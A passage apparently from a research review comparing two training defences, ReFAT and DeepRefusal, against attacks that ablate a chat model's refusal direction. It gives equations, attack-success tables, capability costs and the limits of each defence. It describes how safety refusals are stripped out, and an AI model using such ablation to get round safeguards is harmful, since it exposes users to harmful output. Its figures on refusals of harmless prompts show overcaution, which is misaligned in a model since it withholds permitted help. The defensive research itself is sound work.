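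Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They compute one direction before training and keep it fixed. During training, they ablate it at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

$$x_t^{(l)\prime} = x_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\hat r^{\top}x_t^{(l)}.$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the setting the researchers preferred, training removes the direction from roughly a quarter of the activations. Some training examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to learn to recover and refuse.

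Both studies include a control that used the same examples without ablation. The table gives the attack success rate when researchers ablate the finished model's refusal direction.

| Study and chat model | Original model | Same examples, no ablation in training | Ablation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
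| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their rates aren't comparable. Like Marshall and colleagues, Yu and colleagues used an affine correction, because plain ablation had harmed the models in early trials.

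The last two columns differ only in the ablation. Both start from the same model and train it to imitate refusals on the same examples, so all of these copies would be labeled "SFT". Yet attack success after ablation differs by 25 to 78 points between the columns, so training procedure can matter a great deal even when the content and the label stay the same. Ordinary refusal training gave little protection in most of the models, even though it added thousands of examples of refusing.

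#### What the protection costs

ReFAT had little effect on general ability in Yu and colleagues' tests. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals in all three models, and MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.26 points on a ten-point scale. Mistral complied with 88.4% of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts, down from 92.4%, but the control without ablation fell to the same level. ReFAT needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes (runs of the model over a text) as ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2, the adversarial training method that Lan and colleagues found moved the best direction to an earlier layer, needs more than 2,500 forward passes for each training step.

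DeepRefusal lowered conversation scores more, with MT-Bench falling from 6.89 to 5.94 in Llama 3 8B and from 6.55 to 5.65 in Mistral 7B. Most of the fall came from the training examples rather than the ablation, since the controls scored 6.28 and 5.40. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals, but Llama 3's score on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4%.

The amount of ablation also affects over-refusal. Xie and colleagues varied $p$ in Llama 3 8B and measured both effects.

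| Probability of ablation | Attack success after ablation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appeared abruptly between settings of 0.3 and 0.5, while refusals of harmless prompts rose throughout. For Llama 3 at 0.5, the figure is 0.2% in the main results but 3.3% in this table, so the researchers' own figures vary somewhat.

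When Xie and colleagues gave each layer its own direction, ablation succeeded on 77.4% of prompts after training, compared with 75.8% when they recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do. Yu and colleagues reported good protection for the same Llama model with a recomputed direction, so other details of the two methods may explain why their results differ.

#### Old directions and new ones

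Training that protects a model against attacks using its original refusal direction may still leave it vulnerable to attacks using a new one. Xie and colleagues attacked each defended model twice, once with the direction from the original model and once with a direction computed from the defended model. After DeepRefusal, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 0.0% of prompts with the original direction and 36.9% with the new one. Some of Llama 2's refusal had evidently moved to a direction that difference-in-means could still find.

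Mistral 7B is missing from the table for Xie and colleagues because they did not test it with a fresh direction. The original model gave harmful replies to 36.7% of requests even without an attack, and they took a direction for it only after refusal training.

The protection has other limits. Yu and colleagues found that some optimised prompts still succeeded when they pushed the defended Llama model into another language or slang. They suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts. Xie and colleagues did not consider attacks that fine-tune the model again. In later tests, other researchers have also found some defences weaker than their developers reported.

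Both methods start from chat models that already refuse, so they add to the developers' own training. DeepRefusal used the same added examples and settings on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, but ablation still succeeded on more than a third of prompts in Llama 2 and on none in Gemma. Differences in architecture, pretraining or each developer's earlier refusal training could account for that gap.
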